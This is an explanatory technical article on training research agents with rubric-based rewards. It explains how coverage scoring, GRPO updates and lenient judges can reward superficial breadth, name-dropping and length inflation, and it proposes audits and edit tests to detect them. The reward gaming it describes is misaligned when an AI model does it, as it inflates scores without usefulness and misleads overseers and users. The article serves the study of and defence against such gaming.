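# Superficial breadth and length inflation in research reports trained on coverage rewards

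## How research reports are scored during training

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for sources over many steps and then writing a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell such agents, and several research groups have published open ones. Developers often finish training these agents with reinforcement learning. The model writes reports, a scoring procedure rates each one, and developers update the model so that it is more likely to write the kind of text that scored well. The score usually comes from a checklist written for the question and rises as the report meets more items. Training on this score may lead the model to mention many subtopics without explaining them, and to write longer reports that are no more useful.

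*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open agent built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). At each step, the model reasons in text, calls a search tool, writes the answer, or ties a claim to a source. The tool's output joins the text the model reads before its next step, and the loop runs until the model answers. During training, each attempt can include up to ten tool calls. Such systems write long reports. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives averages of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's and Qwen's agents, and over 9,000 for Gemini's.

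Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the result, as with maths problems that have known answers or code that must pass tests. A report on whether a city should buy electric buses can't be checked this way, because many different reports would be acceptable, the person asking has rarely spelled out what a good one contains, and checking the claims takes outside documents, some of them recent. Many open projects therefore trained their agents on short questions with known answers instead. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, argues that this pushes agents towards collecting scattered facts, when research also requires planning, checking sources against each other and combining them. Training on short questions does seem to transfer poorly to reports. Search-R1, an agent trained this way, averaged 14.9 points across the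 four long-form benchmarks that Shao and colleagues used, against 65.6 for their own model, though part of that gap comes from Search-R1 giving no citations.

### One training step

The usual substitute for an answer key is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. The term comes from educational testing, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey that orders rubrics from a single overall judgment to small yes-or-no propositions. The rubrics used in this training are at or near the yes-or-no end of that range. Human experts wrote the 2,593 criteria of *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with about 26 criteria per task, but that is too expensive for thousands of training questions, so a language model normally writes the training rubrics. In DR Tulu, the model writes them after a web or paper search on the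 question. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by building a tree of sub-questions with supporting documents, then derives both the research question and its rubric from the tree.

For the question about buses, the policy, which is the model under training, makes several attempts, each with its own searches and finished report. DR Tulu uses eight attempts per question. A judge, which is another language model, then receives the question, one report and one criterion, and scores how well the report fits that criterion from 0 to 2. The judge is instructed to consider only that criterion, so if it is checking whether the report covers cold weather and follows its instructions, it cannot take off points for four pages of padding around the sentence on cold weather. The training code halves the score to give 0, 0.5 or 1, and the judge moves on to the next criterion.

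A weighted sum combines the verdicts into one reward for the report. Developers usually add smaller rewards for correct formatting, good citations and sufficient searching. Zhu and colleagues, for example, give the rubric 50% of the total weight, formatting and citations 20% each, and searching 10%.

The update compares the reports with each other. Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), whose arithmetic Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Four reports with rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so their adjusted values are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes the text of the 0.7 report more likely and that of the 0.5 report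 less likely, and the other two contribute nothing. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 would give the same result, since only differences within the group count. Shao and colleagues therefore prune their rubrics to favor criteria that separate the reports. They add new criteria during training, drop any on which all eight reports scored the same, and keep at most five per question, choosing those with the widest spread of scores.

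The adjusted value applies to everything the policy wrote. If the 0.7 report earned its extra tenth with one sentence and also contained three pages of background, the update makes both more likely. Over many questions, background unrelated to the score should appear in losing reports about as often as in winning ones, so the effect should average out. But text that tends to appear when a report meets extra criteria is still reinforced. This would include a habit of adding a section for every conceivable subtopic, because some of those sections will match a criterion.

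StepFun trains its agent with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, but this agent also receives a single reward after it completes the report.

### The scoring formula

Shao and colleagues write the rubric score of a report $y$ on a question $x$ as

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{x,k}\,\mathrm{JUDGE}(r_{x,k},\,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_{x,k}>0} w_{x,k}}$$

Here $r_{x,k}$ is the $k$-th of $K$ criteria, $w_{x,k}$ is its weight, and JUDGE returns 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria that describe desirable properties have positive weights, and those that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a report that fully meets every desirable criterion and shows no listed fault scores 1, and a report scores below zero if its penalties for faults exceed its credit for desirable properties.

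An invented rubric for the bus question shows the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the effect of cold weather on range | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compares lifetime cost with diesel | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Discusses the grid connection at the depot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gives a figure that its cited source does not support | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 6.5 and the positive weights sum to 8, so the report scores 0.81. With an unsupported figure in it, the same report would score (6.5 − 2) / 8, or 0.56. Finishing the half-done cost comparison would raise the score from 0.81 to 1. A report with nothing on cost would still get 5/8, or 0.63, which may be too high if the council has to decide on cost. Because the scoring is additive, points from one criterion can make up for points missing on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes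 a policy that fails to address the decision and makes up the lost points with material nobody asked for.

Other projects vary the details. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no verdicts and words the faults positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding a fault earns points. Zhu and colleagues have the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4. StepFun began with the same three verdicts as DR Tulu but dropped the middle one, because strong judge models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, on which items a report had "partially" satisfied. Under StepFun's rule, a half-met desirable criterion earns nothing and a half-present fault counts in full, which would lower the example's score from 0.81 to 0.63. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, still uses the basic form. It scores its test reports on ResearchRubrics by dividing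 the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights, and it keeps the deductions for faults.

None of these formulas has a term for length. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the weighted share of criteria met to recall, which in information retrieval is the share of the wanted material that a search finds. A score that rises with the number or weight of criteria met is a coverage reward. Ryu and colleagues point out that such a score does not penalize redundant or unnecessary content unless a criterion addresses it.

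### Why developers adopted rubrics

Rubrics replaced a single overall score, which came either from a judge's rating or from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Gunjal and colleagues object that such reward models tend to overfit to surface features, such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of paired comparisons. With a rubric, a developer can see which items a report satisfied and which it missed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this more interpretable and controllable than an overall rating, but warn that the rubric is still only a proxy for quality. Shao and colleagues also expected concrete items to leave less room for the judge's biases and to make scores more consistent between runs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports relative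 gains of 5.4% to 6.9% on three instruction-following benchmarks, where other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 31% over training on a plain 1–10 rating, measured on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. That result gives limited support to the weighted-sum formula above, because it comes from a variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating. The weighted sum did somewhat worse. HealthBench also scores by rubric, so the test has the same form as the training signal.

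### Superficial breadth and length inflation

Superficial breadth means mentioning many subtopics without the explanation or analysis that would make the mention useful. Two invented passages, with invented figures, show what is missing. One report on the bus question might contain this:

> Cold weather is another factor to consider. Low temperatures can reduce battery performance and therefore range, so operators in colder regions should take seasonal conditions into account when planning their fleets.

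Another might contain this:

Cold weather shortens an electric bus's range mostly because the cabin heater runs off the same battery as the motor. A bus with 300 kWh of usable charge that uses 1.2 kWh per kilometre covers 250 km on a mild day. At −10 °C, a 10 kW heater adds 0.5 kWh per kilometre at an average speed of 20 km/h, which cuts the range to about 176 km. Longer routes need a midday charge or a separate fuel-burning heater.

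A transport planner can act on the explained passage by checking it against the timetable, but learns nothing new from the passage that only names the subtopic. Yet the criterion in the table reads "addresses the effect of cold weather on range", so a judge could fairly give either passage a verdict of 1, worth three points. The bare mention takes about 30 words and the explanation about 75, so a policy can fit two mentions in the space of one explanation and score on two criteria instead of one.

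More specific criteria make bluffing harder, but they can still fail to reward explanation. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that only name a topic ("should discuss benchmarks") from criteria that state what the report must contain ("should mention benchmarks A and B"). They note that a model may do well on the vaguer kind by mentioning a point superficially or making facts up. When a language model wrote the rubric without searching, 22% of its criteria stated the required content, compared with 56% after an initial search. But a report can meet even "should mention benchmarks A and B" by naming A and B without explaining either.

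Length inflation is growth in length without a matching gain in usefulness to the reader. The term comes from Li and colleagues, who apply it to everything a model generates, including its reasoning before the answer. For research agents, the length that matters most to the reader is the report's. Length inflation and superficial breadth often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a two-page report that lists twenty considerations in a line each has superficial breadth even though it is short. A report is inflated if it explains the cabin heater in depth in the introduction, then repeats the explanation in a section on winter and in the conclusion.

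A report can also be long because the question is broad. *ResearchRubrics* classifies research questions by breadth, depth and ambiguity. A broad question, such as a comparison of electric bus fleets in twelve cities, needs a report long enough to cover each city. Word count alone cannot distinguish such a report from a padded one. *CogGen* (2026), a framework for generating research reports, instructs its grader to judge depth separately from length, so that a concise report with real analysis counts as deep but a long report of surface-level facts does not.

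The fair comparison is between reports on the same question, either from one group of attempts or from the same policy earlier and later in training. The breadth of the question is then fixed, so any difference in length must have another cause. The next step is to check whether the extra text gives the reader something the question called for. In the bus example, 45 more words on cold weather do, but a new heading on the history of the trolleybus probably doesn't, even if it matches a criterion.

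## Check what the reward pays for before training

Before training, a developer already has the rubrics, the judge and the untrained policy, which can write sample reports. These are enough to find out what kinds of text will raise a coverage reward. One check adds up the rubric's weights to see where they are concentrated. Another makes small edits to finished reports and records how the score changes. Both look for weaknesses in the scoring formula itself.

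### Each criterion pays a fixed amount

Under additive scoring, a criterion adds its weight to the total whether meeting it took a page of reasoning or half a sentence. Suppose all weights are positive and the judge answers yes or no. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the total weight. The gain doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on which other criteria the report meets.

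*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares a correct triage decision with a reminder to stay hydrated. At equal weights, both receive the same reward, but the triage decision takes clinical reasoning that the model often gets wrong, while the model can give the reminder with almost no training beyond pre-training. Maximizing expected reward therefore doesn't favor the triage decision. Real rubrics contain similar pairs. One training rubric in the paper has 32 criteria for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It gives a weight of 10 to listing concrete warning signs and a weight of 8 to stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said.

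An invented rubric for the bus question shows how brief mentions can outscore analysis. One criterion, with a weight of 3, requires a worked lifetime cost comparison with diesel for the city's own routes. Eleven others have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 14, and a report can meet any of them by mentioning a subtopic, such as driver training, noise or battery recycling. A report with the cost comparison and four mentions scores 7/14, or 0.5. A report with all eleven mentions and no cost comparison scores 11/14, or 0.79. If the comparison takes 300 words and each mention takes 30, the higher-scoring report is also shorter, at 330 words against 420.

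Raising the weight on the cost comparison to 8 lets the report with the analysis win by 12/19 to 11/19, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add mentions. Each extra 30-word mention still adds 1/19 to the score, so the policy gains by adding the seven that this report left out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tripling the weight of critical criteria during training did not improve the results.

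The formula would give full marks to a report with the cost comparison and all eleven mentions, but analysis is a less reliable way to earn points. If the judge accepts the policy's cost comparison one time in five, attempting it earns 0.6 points on average, while a mention a tenth as long earns nearly 1 point. GRPO makes this worse because it compares reports only within each group. If 5% of the policy's reports contain a sound cost comparison, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain none, and in those groups the criterion has no effect on the update. A mention that appears in half of the reports will affect the update in almost every group, because some reports will have it and others won't.

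A result from Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that many criteria are easy to meet without adding substance. They had an untrained model with 7 billion parameters answer medical questions, and a panel of three stronger models graded the answers. The model's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.75 when the researchers put the rubric into its instructions. On science questions it rose from 0.30 to 0.65. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, and scored lower without them mainly because it hadn't been given the requirements. A developer could run the same comparison on new rubrics and mark the criteria that the untrained policy meets once they are in its instructions. Some of these criteria will be substantive, but the list is a good place to look for ones that aren't.

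The policy isn't given the rubric during training, so it has to cover subtopics without knowing which ones will match. The formula has no term for length, so a section that matches nothing doesn't lower the reward. If one section in four matches a criterion of weight 1, twenty one-line sections earn 5 points on average, which is more than the cost comparison earns when it succeeds. A fixed reward per criterion could therefore produce both superficial breadth and length inflation.

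This argument identifies which reports would score highest, but it doesn't show that training will find them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same reservation about its own version of the argument. An update can only strengthen text that the policy already writes some of the time, training stops after a limited number of steps, and many developers add a penalty for drifting far from the original model. A criterion that takes few words to meet is also not necessarily a bad one. For example, telling a patient to seek urgent care takes one sentence, which may be the most useful in the answer.

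### Auditing the rubric's weights

The argument is more worrying if most of a rubric's weight is on criteria that a report can meet by adding text. A report meets a presence criterion by containing something and an absence criterion by avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort criteria by what each one requires the judge to check. They sorted 12,956 criteria, written for 500 questions, from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. They then did the same with HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

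| What the judge checks | Example | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Specific statement | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% |
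| Style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| **All presence criteria** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| Correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statement | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Forbidden content | Does not invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| **All absence criteria** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

The remaining 1% or so fits neither class. HealthBench is more balanced partly because it includes criteria with negative points.

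The 90.2% figure overstates how much a policy can earn just by mentioning topics. Criteria that a report can meet that way carry only 3.3% of the weight, while about half of the weight is on specific statements. A model has to know that plasma volume rises faster than red cell mass to state it, but it can do so in one sentence, without analysis. The labels are also approximate because a language model assigned them. For example, it labeled a HealthBench criterion about the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions as a list of items, although the criterion looks more like a specific statement. Mahmoud and colleagues offer the imbalance as a plausible reason for what they saw in training. They did not test this by changing the weights, which they name as a next step.

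They attribute the imbalance to contents being easier to list than faults. A rubric writer can list the facts, names and disclaimers an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead, ramble or get a detail wrong. Someone who has read two transport studies could name a dozen subtopics for the bus question in advance, but the faults depend on what each report contains. One might use an outdated battery price, another might count on an expired subsidy, and a third might spend a page on trolleybuses.

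A general criterion such as "contains irrelevant material" avoids having to predict each fault, but with a yes-or-no verdict it applies only once. A report that loses 2 points for its first irrelevant section loses nothing for the next five, while each extra subtopic that matches a criterion earns more points. Faults are also harder to judge than coverage. The judge can confirm that a report mentions the depot's grid connection by finding one passage, but to confirm that the report contains no false statement, it has to check every claim, often without access to the sources.

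The same tilt appears in rubrics for research reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write rubrics and then uses those rubrics to train a research agent. Its rubric-writing instructions give key criteria a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and errors only −1 or −2. Clear sections are a key criterion worth 5 when the question calls for a clear structure, while conciseness is optional and worth at most 2 even when the question calls for it. A rubric with ten positive criteria averaging 3 and two error criteria at −2 would have 4 of its 34 points on errors, or 12%.

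Counting negative weights can also mislead, so an audit should classify each criterion by whether a report could improve its score by adding text. The instructions from Lv and colleagues describe error criteria as covering "missing" as well as "incorrect" elements. Deducting points for leaving out the depot's grid connection has the same effect as rewarding a report for mentioning it, so the audit should count that deduction as a presence criterion. However, "avoids unsupported figures" is an absence criterion even though its weight is positive.

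Experts who write rubrics by hand can give faults more weight. In *ResearchRubrics*, weights run from −5 to 5, and the negative ones penalize inaccuracy, irrelevance and verbosity. A separate synthesis category covers whether a report connects information from several sources or only lists facts.

That category matters because the split between presence and absence does not separate a mention from an analysis. "Mentions lifetime cost" and "derives lifetime cost from the city's routes" are both presence criteria. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, labels each of its 101 rubric items as either coverage or quality. An audit of a report rubric could record whether each criterion checks for presence or absence, whether it concerns coverage or quality, and whether one added sentence would meet it. The developer would then add up the weight in each group. In the invented bus rubric,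 11 of the 14 points, or 79%, would go to criteria that one sentence can meet.

The audit should list formatting criteria separately. A general report rubric in *Dr. Bench* (2025), another benchmark, gives 1 point for headings, 2 for an introduction, body and conclusion, and 2 for stating the research question at the start. A fixed template could earn these 5 points on any topic. The rubric gives another 2 points for reasoning by cause and effect or by comparison. If the formatting criteria were used as a training reward, the policy would quickly learn the template, and the criteria would stop affecting training once every report in a group earned the points. By then, the policy would put the same headings on every report.

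### Editing answers and rescoring them

An audit checks only the wording of the criteria, but the reward also depends on how the judge applies them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests both together. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and rescored the results. They chose edits that resemble what policies do after training on rubrics. With additive scoring, the average reward changed as follows, in points out of 100.

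| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Add a high-risk test that the patient does not need | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase should not change the score, so the 1.1-point change it produced is a rough estimate of the noise. Naming an item raises the score by well over that, with an interval from 5.9 to 8.7. The changes for the needless test, the bare topic and the deleted recommendation are too small to tell apart from noise.

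So the reward did not credit every mention. In a report on buses, "charging infrastructure is an important consideration" names the topic, while "options include pantograph chargers" names an item. If the clinical result carries over, only the second would receive any reward, although neither would help the council decide. A policy trained on such a reward should learn to fill its reports with specific names, which can make superficial text look well informed.

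Deleting the key recommendation barely changed the score, which is probably the most troubling result. This may be partly because the medical rubrics have around 30 criteria each, so an average criterion is worth about 3 points out of 100 and losing one is hard to see in the total. Naming an item added about as much as two average criteria, so an answer that loses its key recommendation and gains a name should score about 6 points higher. Adding the needless test loses no points for a different reason, since no criterion forbids it. An audit would show this as missing weight on absence criteria.

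Seven points out of 100 is a lot in GRPO. In the earlier example of four reports, one unexplained name would have moved a report's score by roughly one standard deviation.

The reward for naming differs a lot between domains. The researchers repeated the test on 300 training questions in each of four domains and added an edit that inserts correct, relevant but unrequested material. They also had a judge decide whether each answer was free of repetition and unhelpful material.

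| | Medicine | Dialogue | Writing | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for naming an item | +7.3 | +2.4 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Reward for adding unrequested substance | +22.7 | +17.9 | +18.9 | +10.8 |
| Answers whose reward did not change after naming, out of 300 | 37 | 66 | 71 | 195 |
| Change in share of answers free of redundancy, after naming (points) | −17.0 | −29.2 | −25.6 | −26.8 |
| The same, after adding substance (points) | −25.0 | −33.6 | −37.5 | −31.9 |

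Naming an item clearly raises the reward in medicine and raises it a little in dialogue. In writing, the interval for the effect includes zero. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers, because the criteria there require work that a name can't replace, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law. Better criteria therefore seem able to remove the reward for bare names, though the comparison doesn't show whether the criteria or the subject made the difference. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria per question and include negative weights, while rubrics in the other domains have 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. The report rubrics in *ResearchRubrics* are closer in size to the medical ones.

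Adding unrequested substance raised scores in every domain, including science. These additions are accurate and on topic, so they aren't superficial in the way a bare name is, but they made the answers more redundant. A rubric can be specific enough to resist name-dropping and still reward length inflation. The placement of the extra material made little difference. In medicine, answers gained 41.4 points when the material was added at the end and 40.3 points when a similar amount was woven into the text. Only 35 of the medical answers allowed a fair comparison, and both versions were much longer than the originals, which is why these gains exceed the 22.7 points in the table.

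The test identifies incentives better than it predicts how a trained policy will turn out. In later training, answers became less appropriate to the question in science, where naming added nothing to the reward, and more appropriate in writing, where unrequested substance raised the reward nearly as much as it did in medicine. The researchers do not explain the writing result.

### Adapting the test to research reports

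Edited reports can show whether a rubric penalizes superficial breadth, because the developer knows exactly what changed. Another check is whether a rubric ranks pairs of reports the same way readers do. Lv and colleagues collected 5,651 such pairs, ranked by 16 expert annotators. On held-out pairs, general rubrics written by people picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, and those from the trained rubric writer reached 65.7%. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, so there is little room for improvement. But these pairs can't show whether a rubric penalizes superficial breadth, because the researchers wanted harder comparisons and filtered out reports that gathered material superficially without coherent reasoning before the experts saw them.

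Edit tests already exist for other faults in reports. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts with false ones in each of 750 reports, then checked whether the rubric scored the original higher. Rubrics written from the question alone failed on 99 of the 750 pairs (13.2%), while rubrics built from collected evidence failed on 46 (6.1%). Criteria that state the expected fact make a false one easier to catch, but a rubric could pass this test and still reward a report for merely mentioning a topic.

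*RubricAtlas* (2026) tests both missing content and padding, using 30 reports from three agents. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut that question's score from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for questions that didn't rely on the deleted passages barely changed, so the drop was due to the missing content and not just to a shorter report. These judges did much better than the reward in the clinical test, which barely changed when the key recommendation was deleted. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because *RubricAtlas* measured the score for a single question and the clinical test measured the whole reward.

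The padding results were less clear. Making the reports 40% longer with irrelevant text, or repeating paragraphs, changed the scores by between 0 and 1.1 points, and every interval included zero. With 30 reports, the test could rule out only effects above about 3 points. There was also no sign that padding lowers the score. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, but a reward that doesn't penalize padding would leave a policy free to pad whenever the extra text had any chance of matching a criterion.

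A test for superficial breadth needs edits that add mentions or remove explanations. The edits proposed below are based on the clinical test, and their value for reports is unproven.

| Edit to the report | What a sound reward should do |
|---|---|
| Add a heading with one sentence on a related subtopic | Stay level or fall |
| Add a table with row and column labels but empty cells | Fall |
| Name a specific product, law or study without using it | Stay level |
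| Replace an explanation with a one-sentence mention | Fall clearly |
| Delete the answer to the main question | Fall sharply |
| Repeat a paragraph in the conclusion | Fall |
| Insert a section from a report on another question | Fall |
| Paraphrase a section | Stay level |

For the bus question, the developer would replace the passage about the cabin heater with the one that says cold weather can reduce range. If the score stays the same, the cold-weather criterion rewards only a mention of the topic, and the developer can rewrite the criterion to require an estimate of winter range on the city's routes.

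A person or model can make the edits with or without seeing the rubric. In the clinical test, the naming edits used rubric items, so they measure how much a mention raises the reward when it matches the rubric. A policy in training has to guess what the rubric contains, so its average mention would raise the reward less. Training would reinforce a general habit, such as adding a section on every neighboring subtopic, and edits made without the rubric would estimate the reward for that habit. Running both versions would show how much of the gain depends on knowing the rubric.

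In *RubricAtlas*, one judge's scores fell by 2.5 points when it rescored unchanged reports, a larger change than any padding effect. The developer should rescore the unedited reports alongside the edited ones and measure each edit against that second score. With 30 reports, the intervals were about 2 points either way, and halving them would take about 120 reports. Even a 1-point gain from padding may matter in training when the reports in a group have similar scores.

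When an edit earns points it shouldn't, the verdicts on individual criteria help to locate the cause. Sometimes the criterion requires too little, and a judge that applies it correctly gives points for a bare mention. In other cases the criterion requires an explanation, and the judge gives credit without finding one. Rescoring the same edits with a stronger judge should remove many of the undeserved points in the second case but not in the first. It also helps to repeat the test on reports from a partly trained policy, because naming an item earns nothing more once the reports already name it, and the remaining criteria that are easiest to satisfy may be different.

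## Test whether the judge favours length and formatting

Suppose a longer report on the bus question scores ten points higher than a shorter one. It may deserve the higher score because it contains more of what the council asked for. The judge may also have accepted brief mentions where the criteria required explanations, or it may favor long reports or those with many headings, lists and tables. A developer who mistakes real content for bias will penalize useful reports, and correcting for length won't fix a judge that accepts brief mentions in place of explanations.

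| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The report contains more of what the question asks for | Replace the passages that meet some criteria with filler of the same length | The score falls by about the weight of those criteria |
| The judge credits a mention as full treatment | Have stronger judges recheck the criteria it credited | They reject many of them |
| The judge favors length | Pad the report without adding content | The score rises |
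| The judge favors formatting | Remove headings, lists and tables but keep the content | The score falls |

Several causes can apply to the same judge, so it makes sense to run all four tests.

### Changing length and formatting while the content stays fixed

Padding has to add words without adding anything a criterion could match. The unrequested material that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* inserted is unsuitable because some of it may have met criteria. Restating what the report already says is safer. A developer could have a language model lengthen each section using only the claims already in it, have a second model list the claims in both versions, and discard any pair whose lists differ.

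The padding test in *RubricAtlas* was similar to this one, and its results are evidence against a large preference for length in those judges, but not against a small one.

To test whether the judge favours formatting, the developer would turn headings into opening sentences, lists into prose, and tables into sentences with the same figures. A table of winter range for three bus models, for example, would become three sentences. These changes usually alter the length too, so the developer would make four versions of each report: short and plain, short and formatted, long and plain, and long and formatted. Comparing versions of the same length shows the effect of formatting, and comparing versions in the same format shows the effect of length.

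The plain version should lose points on criteria that reward clear structure, so the developer should look at the verdicts on content. If the judge gives "compares lifetime cost with diesel" half credit when the figures are in prose and full credit when the same figures are in a table, it is rewarding the formatting.

A test that finds no preference may just be too weak to detect one. *CHERRL* (2026) injects known biases into judges, and a developer can check the test in a similar way by telling a copy of the judge to favour long reports, rerunning the padding test, and seeing whether the scores rise. If they don't, a null result for the real judge is only weak evidence that it has no preference for length.

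### When the judge accepts a mention as full treatment

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a judge gives credit that an answer hasn't earned. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. Every 25 training steps, the training judge and a panel of three stronger models checked the model's answers to 300 test questions. When the training judge credited a criterion that it hadn't credited at the previous check, the researchers counted the new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

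| Share of new credits that were wrong, by rubric weight | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits were for criteria that the answers didn't meet. This share also rose by about 25 points in training runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem. With the strong judge, the share didn't trend upward, but roughly one in five or six new credits in medicine was still wrong.

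The weak judge would have passed many ordinary checks. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts, while the strong judge agreed on 92%. The gap was smaller when both judges were compared with medical experts on a separate set of answers. The weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong judge 80.2 on a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails.

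A judge that agrees with experts 83% of the time can still give many wrong credits, because the untrained model meets few of the criteria. Suppose an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria. At GPT-4o-mini's error rates, the judge will miss about 7 of those and wrongly credit about 10 others, so more than a third of its 28 credits will be wrong. Training makes this worse because it reinforces text that earned credit, whether or not the credit was deserved. A developer choosing a judge should therefore measure what share of its credits are wrong, as well as how often it agrees with experts.

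Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted all 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs by type. GPT-5.4 described each error in a sentence, and a smaller model assigned that sentence to a category, so the shares are approximate. The last two shares come from subtraction, and the bus examples are invented.

| What the judge did | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a criterion that requires two | 32.9% | "Compares purchase and running costs", credited for purchase costs alone |
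| Matched only the broad topic | 21.1% | "States how much heating reduces winter range", credited for saying that winter affects buses |
| Inferred a claim that the answer doesn't make | 17.9% | "Recommends a pilot", credited because the report sounds cautious |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% | "Recommends depot charging and explains why", credited for the recommendation |
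| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% | "Gives the battery's usable capacity", credited for its total capacity |
| Accepted fewer items than required | 3.1% | "Names three suppliers", credited for two |

Giving credit for a match on the broad topic alone is the error that most directly rewards superficial breadth. Accepting a claim without its reason has a similar effect, because the policy can omit the explanation and still get credit. Together, these errors make up 37.7% of the wrong credits, but most of the strong judge's credits were sound. If topic matches were also 21.1% of the strong judge's errors, they would account for only 3% to 4% of its new credits in medicine, compared with about 14% for the weak judge at the end of training.

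The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. A better judge therefore reduces topic matching without eliminating it. Answers in this study were limited to 2,000 tokens. It is unclear whether judges make more of these errors on reports several times that length, though such reports would contain more loosely related passages for them to accept.

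Some lenient credit comes from the judge's instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges that when a criterion says "such as", "for example" or "including", an answer doesn't have to contain every example listed. In their example, a criterion calls for practical ways to save electricity, such as lowering the thermostat, using LED bulbs and unplugging devices, and an answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets it. A judge that follows this rule correctly will give full credit for one named item, so replacing the judge won't help. The developer has to change the instruction or state in the criterion how many items it requires.

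*ResearchRubrics* compared nine experts' verdicts on 303 research reports with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also answer "partially satisfied". A bare mention of a subtopic could easily count as "partially satisfied", so judges and readers may disagree about it. Relative to the number of criteria in each category, disagreements were also somewhat more common on use of references and on synthesis, the category most relevant to superficial breadth.

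More precise criteria seem to help, depending on who writes them. Adding brief examples to the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, possibly because the rewriting changed what they required. In *DEER*, domain experts wrote statements for each task specifying what a good report should contain. One statement requires a report on an algorithm to derive the rate of convergence and explain what the rate depends on. Judges ordered pairs of reports the same way as experts 76% of the time with only the general rubric, and 84% of the time with the statements added. A judge given a description of an adequate explanation should be less likely to mistake a mention of the topic for an explanation, although *DEER* measured overall agreement and did not test this error separately.

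### Evidence that judges favor length and formatting

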